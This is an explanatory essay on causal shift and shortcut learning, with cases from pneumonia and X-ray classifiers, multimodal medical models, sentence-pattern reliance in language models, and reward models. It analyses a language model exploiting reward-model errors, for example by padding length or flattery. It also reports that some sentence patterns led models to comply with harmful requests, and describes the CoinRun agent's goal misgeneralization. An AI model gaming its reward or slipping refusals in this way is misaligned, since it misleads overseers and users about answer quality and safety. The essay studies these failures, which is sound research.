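How the modeller chooses also matters. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled examples is only guaranteed to work for gaps larger than about the square root of that expression. With 50 examples and 512 candidates, and leaving out constant factors, this means a gap of 0.35 instead of 0.12. Kostin and colleagues' procedure avoids the loss in two steps:

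1. Fit a new predictor to half of the labelled examples, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If none remain, use the new predictor.
2. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discard those that are too far from the average, and repeat until nothing changes.

The first step ensures that the result is never much worse than ignoring the training data altogether.

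Their main example has two causes and two effects of the label:

Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ := Y + noise, X₄ := Y + noise

All the noise terms have variance 1. In the new environment, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an extra shift of t, while the process behind X₄ stays the same. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictors fitted to the training data. The last column gives the gap between the first two.

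| shift t | all four features | causes and X₄ | causes only | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.61 |

The first two predictors are equally accurate around t = 1.2. The predictor that uses all the features beats the one that uses only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. Nastl and Hardt's results would look like this if most of the shifts in their tasks were moderate. The gap grows with the square of t, so a few labels are enough to reject the unstable predictor after a large shift.

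In simulations of this example, Kostin and colleagues compared a modeller who knew the causal graph and what had shifted with one who knew neither and tried all 16 subsets of the features. Both ended up with the predictor that uses all the features after a small shift, and with the one that uses the causes and X₄ after a large shift. With only four labelled examples, causal knowledge made a clear difference only for medium shifts, where a longer list of candidate subsets led to larger errors. Causal knowledge should matter more when there are many features, because it shortens that list. With d features there are 2^d subsets, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 0.7d, so choosing among all of them can take about as many labels as fitting a new linear model.

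Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which coloured light passes through polarising filters to a set of sensors. Researchers know the device's causal graph and can intervene on its parts. The task was to predict one sensor reading after an intervention that had not occurred in training and that caused a strong shift. ERM on the training data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. In this test, a predictor restricted to features chosen for their stability beat one that used every feature, on real measurements and without any deployment labels. Kostin and colleagues' procedure had a low error with few labels, and it began to outperform picking the best-scoring candidate as the number of labels grew.

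In a second test, the task was to predict the brightness of the light source from photographs taken inside the tunnel. ERM, IRM and Group DRO all learned nearly the same predictor from the three training environments, and all had high errors in the new one. The procedure came close to the best of 21 candidates with few labels, and to a predictor fitted to the new environment with more. Picking the best-scoring candidate sometimes did worse than ignoring the training data.

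The third test used the activity of ten genes in human cells, and unrecorded genes affect many of these ten. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, so Kostin and colleagues gave their procedure all 512 subsets of the nine genes used as features. This test therefore shows how well the procedure can choose between predictors using a few labels when the modeller has no causal knowledge.

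## Does the theory explain failures of medical classifiers and large language models?

The theory explains several medical failures well, because researchers know how the records were produced and have sometimes changed the suspected cause and measured the result. The same explanations are often plausible for language models but harder to test, because nobody has a list of the variables in a large body of text.

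### The model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One system learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which brought their risk below the average. The paper's model found the same pattern in the records of 14,199 patients.

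The causal graph has two paths from asthma to death, a direct one and one through intensive care (asthma → intensive care → death). The features left out intensive care, a direct cause of the outcome, so P(death | asthma) depends on how many asthmatics receive it.

Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% without it, and 90% of them receive it. Their observed death rate is then 6.5%, compared with, say, 11% for everyone else. If a hospital trusts the model and sends asthmatics home, 20% of them die. The death rates with and without intensive care are the same as before, but acting on the model's predictions has changed P(care | asthma).

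Using only the recorded causes of death as features would not have prevented this, because asthma is one of them. Caruana and colleagues could see the problem because their model adds up a separate curve for each feature, and an expert can delete or redraw any curve. Deleting the asthma curve would make the model treat asthmatics like otherwise similar patients, which would still understate their risk if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous.

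The treatment explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues did not test it. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death in pneumonia records from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. In newer intensive-care records, which list treatments, they found that patients with very high blood sodium died less often than those with moderately high sodium. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes starting at about the sodium level where the risk of death began to fall. The pattern was similar for very high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, and a treatment that replaces kidney function. These records support the treatment explanation for sodium and creatinine, but not specifically for asthma.

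Selection could also contribute. If hospitals have a lower threshold of severity for admitting asthmatics, the asthmatics in the records will have had milder pneumonia than other patients to begin with. Sending them home would then be less dangerous than the treatment explanation implies, though the model would still be wrong about asthmatics in general.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the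 NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia on the combined test set. A second network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The hospital is therefore a common cause of the token's appearance and pneumonia (token ← hospital → pneumonia), and the association between them does not hold at a hospital with different tokens and patients.

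Zech and colleagues tested this by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| pneumonia at Mount Sinai | pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
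| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The third column is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because the AUC rises as the hospital becomes more informative. The harm in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the AUCs of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

In 2020, researchers trying to detect COVID-19 often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals.

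DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models lost as much performance. To test whether the gap arose because the new hospitals counted a positive laboratory test even if the lungs looked normal, they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The gap remained. Finally, they swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image. The networks' predictions moved toward the label that usually came with the new marker, and moved more than they did after swaps of random patches of the same size, which shows that the networks used the markers.

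Comparing environments can't help with such data, because each source contains only one label. Testing at a second hospital may not be enough either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. A shortcut based on these would still work there, so the model would seem to be using information from the lungs.

### Multimodal medical models in 2026

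Companies train large multimodal models, which answer questions about images, on far more varied data than any hospital has, yet some of the old shortcuts have reappeared. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung, with a chest drain that is visible on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites work in which six models based on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. The drain is an effect of the diagnosis, so it is missing in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The comparison alone doesn't prove that the models use the drain, since patients with drains may differ in other ways.

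*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar shortcut by editing images. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy, so ink goes with cancer in photographs (ink ← suspicion → biopsy). The researchers added purple dots to generated pictures of healthy skin and asked OpenFlamingo-3B, a small open model, whether the lesion was malignant. The dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy for both light and dark skin. When the prompt also contained 16 example photographs with their diagnoses, the dots still had an effect for dark skin but not for light skin. A model's shortcuts can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on training.

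A model can answer questions about a chest X-ray correctly without using the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight open systems. One multimodal model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" whatever the image showed. A language model that received only the text of the questions was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the five multimodal models. On a group of questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 91.8%.

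They then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. The three multimodal models that responded sensibly to the image kept 46% to 52% of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. A simple classifier that saw only the X-ray also kept 40% of its answers, because it misread many of the new images. Most of the multimodal models' apparent heavy reliance on the question may therefore be plain inaccuracy.

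In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) changed only the lesion. They collected 219 images from colonoscopies, X-rays, ultrasound and other scans in which experts had outlined a lesion. They used an image-editing model to fill in the outlined area to match its surroundings. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the same image. The table gives the range across nine commercial models.

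| image | share in which the model reported the lesion |
|---|---|
| original | 82.9–88.8% |
| lesion erased | 41.1–61.6% |
| different image without a lesion | 9.0–30.9% |
| blank | 0% |

If the models had answered "yes" only because the question named a lesion, the last three rows would be the same. Something left in the erased images must have suggested a lesion. It could be the surrounding tissue, which the models would then be using as a shortcut, or a trace of the lesion itself. Specialists examined 36 of the erased images and agreed that the lesion was gone in 20. On those 20, the models still reported a lesion 43.3% of the time, so visible traces are unlikely to explain everything. The comparison with lesion-free images is less well controlled, because in colonoscopy these often showed a different part of the bowel.

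### Language models that follow the sentence pattern

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models answer from a question's grammatical pattern instead of its meaning. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

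They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a city's country or a musician's genre, always came in its own sentence pattern. At test time they also put facts into the pattern of another subject area. The kind of fact is a common cause of the pattern and the answer, and this swap broke its link to the pattern. The table gives the share of correct answers.

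| model size (parameters) | usual pattern | usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | pattern from another subject | reworded sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% | 84% |

Replacing words with their opposites hardly changed accuracy, but changing the pattern cut it by about half. Larger models handled rewording better, but not a pattern from another subject. Nonsense sentences like the one about Paris led to correct answers at most 24% of the time, so the pattern alone was usually not enough to produce one.

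Some of the lost accuracy may come from questions that had become ambiguous. Shaib and colleagues wrote deliberately vague sentences, along the lines of "X has a fundamental association with Y", to avoid giving the subject away. It is therefore unclear from the wording whether the answer should be a country or a genre, and the pattern is the best clue to what the question means. A model that ignored the pattern couldn't have answered these questions either.

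They also tested models as released, on tasks from a common training collection. OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48% on judging the sentiment of tweets when the prompt used another task's pattern and synonyms for the original words. It fell from 61% to 46% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 84% to 81% on this second task. On tweets, it dropped from 67% to 22% for antonyms but rose from 50% to 67% for rewordings. All its scores on tweets are close to multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests that they come from very few prompts.

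These results are consistent with the common-cause explanation, but they don't establish it because nobody controlled the training data of the released models. The effect matters for safety as well as accuracy. Shaib and colleagues report that some sentence patterns led OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

### Does varied training data solve the problem?

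Varied data removes a shortcut if it breaks the association between the shortcut and the label. Photographs from a thousand farms will not help if the cows stand on grass in all of them. Variety can also create a shortcut. Recognising the hospital could not help a network predict pneumonia in data from Mount Sinai or the NIH alone, but it could in the combined data, because the two had different rates of the disease.

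Even so, the network trained on both hospitals did best in Indiana, with an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.756 for one trained on Mount Sinai alone and 0.725 for one trained on the NIH alone. The confidence intervals are wide, but the extra data seem to have helped more than the new shortcut hurt. Llama-4-Maverick's small loss on sentence pairs is also consistent with broad training having weakened the link between pattern and task.

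On the other hand, OLMo-2 had already trained on about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) when Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned it, yet 21,606 examples were enough to make it depend on sentence patterns. Broad early training evidently doesn't protect a model from later training on a narrow data set. The purple ink example shows that a few examples in a prompt can also change which features a model uses. Large models may therefore have fewer shortcuts that fail everywhere and more that appear only in some contexts, where an average score is unlikely to reveal them. This is a reasonable reading of a handful of experiments, but not yet an established result.

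### When a language model trains against a score

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, usually by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Anything that differs regularly between preferred and rejected answers can raise the score. Better answers are often longer because they contain more detail, so length can stand in for quality. A confident or flattering tone can too, if people tend to prefer it.

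Suppose an answer's length L, measured from the average, is the sum of useful detail D and padding P. These vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and people care only about detail. A reward model that can measure length but not detail will give an answer the score L/2, its best estimate of D. We can now use the score in two ways:

- Generate 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score. It will be about 3.5 units longer than average and contain about 1.8 extra units of detail, as the score predicts. We have selected on length alone, so the relation between length and detail is the same as before, and this is only covariate shift.
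- Train the language model to raise its score. If it learns to add three units of padding to every answer, each score rises by 1.5 and the detail stays the same. P(D | L) has changed, which is concept shift.

In the second case, training has intervened on length. Long answers used to be more detailed, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more detailed, just as setting Y to 3 in the first section's two-variable model didn't change X. Shifts that affect classifiers usually come from outside, but here the training itself causes the shift by rewarding the language model for exploiting errors in the score.

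Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The ideal solution then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example this factor depends only on length, so it would act like selection and leave P(D | L) unchanged. Real training may not reach that solution, and it can also produce answers longer than any in the preference data, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

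Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried two penalties on reward models in 2025, as described earlier. The better one greatly reduced a language model's use of a flattering phrase, but the experimenters had inserted the phrase and knew that it was worthless. Response length is harder to correct for, because some of it comes from useful detail. In the example, a score that was independent of length would contain no information about quality.

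### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent that acts over many steps can also learn the wrong one of two features that always occur together. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a computer game in which it jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

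The mechanism that changed in this environment is the position of the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in every level, so the data could not determine which one the agent should learn. The same problem arises when a digit and a photograph always agree on the label. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less common, because the two goals differ in those levels.

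Unlike a classifier's predictions, an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so an agent that runs past the coin may never return to it. Because it keeps its skills, it pursues the wrong goal competently. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classes this problem, which safety researchers call inner misalignment, under spurious correlation. The theory explains why training can't distinguish the two goals, but it doesn't predict which one the agent will learn. That depends on how the network learns, as it does with simple and complex features in images.

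### What if nobody has listed the variables?

A causal graph needs variables. In a table of patients, the columns provide them, but an X-ray is a grid of pixels and a prompt is a string of words. So someone has to decide that "ink", "hospital" or "flattery" is a variable before using the theory to judge whether it is stable.

One approach is to look for the variables inside the trained model. Janizek and colleagues found the purple ink with a method that compares a model's internal activity with about 20,000 English words and ranks the words by their influence on the answer. They tested it on models that had learned to treat a shape or colour as evidence against a label, using new images in which that shape or colour went with the label. Their method identified the direction of the effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated concepts with the model's outputs.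 Their method failed for features defined by their position in the image. The words it picks also need interpretation, since it called the ink "tattoo" and a scalp "hair". The final evidence came from adding the dots by hand.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper difficulty. Suppose every doctor in the training text is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes a translation masculine could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no training example can show which. Only the first would be a bias about professions. As in CoinRun, distinguishing them requires cases where only one is present, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

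The environments may be unknown too, and data that seems to come from one may come from several. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Text collected from the web isn't sorted into departments like these, so someone would have to divide it in a useful way before applying a method like IRM.

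Even when people can name the variable, changing it in an image may change something else. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions and matching control edits. In the main test, the model reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present and still recognised 84.9% of the real ones. But it did no better than the model they had started from on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, where each pair came from one patient and only one frame showed a polyp. A version that also trained on unedited images did much better on such pairs from a new hospital. However, on a separate set of edited images, it reported 22.0% of the erased lesions, compared with 8.3% for the first version.
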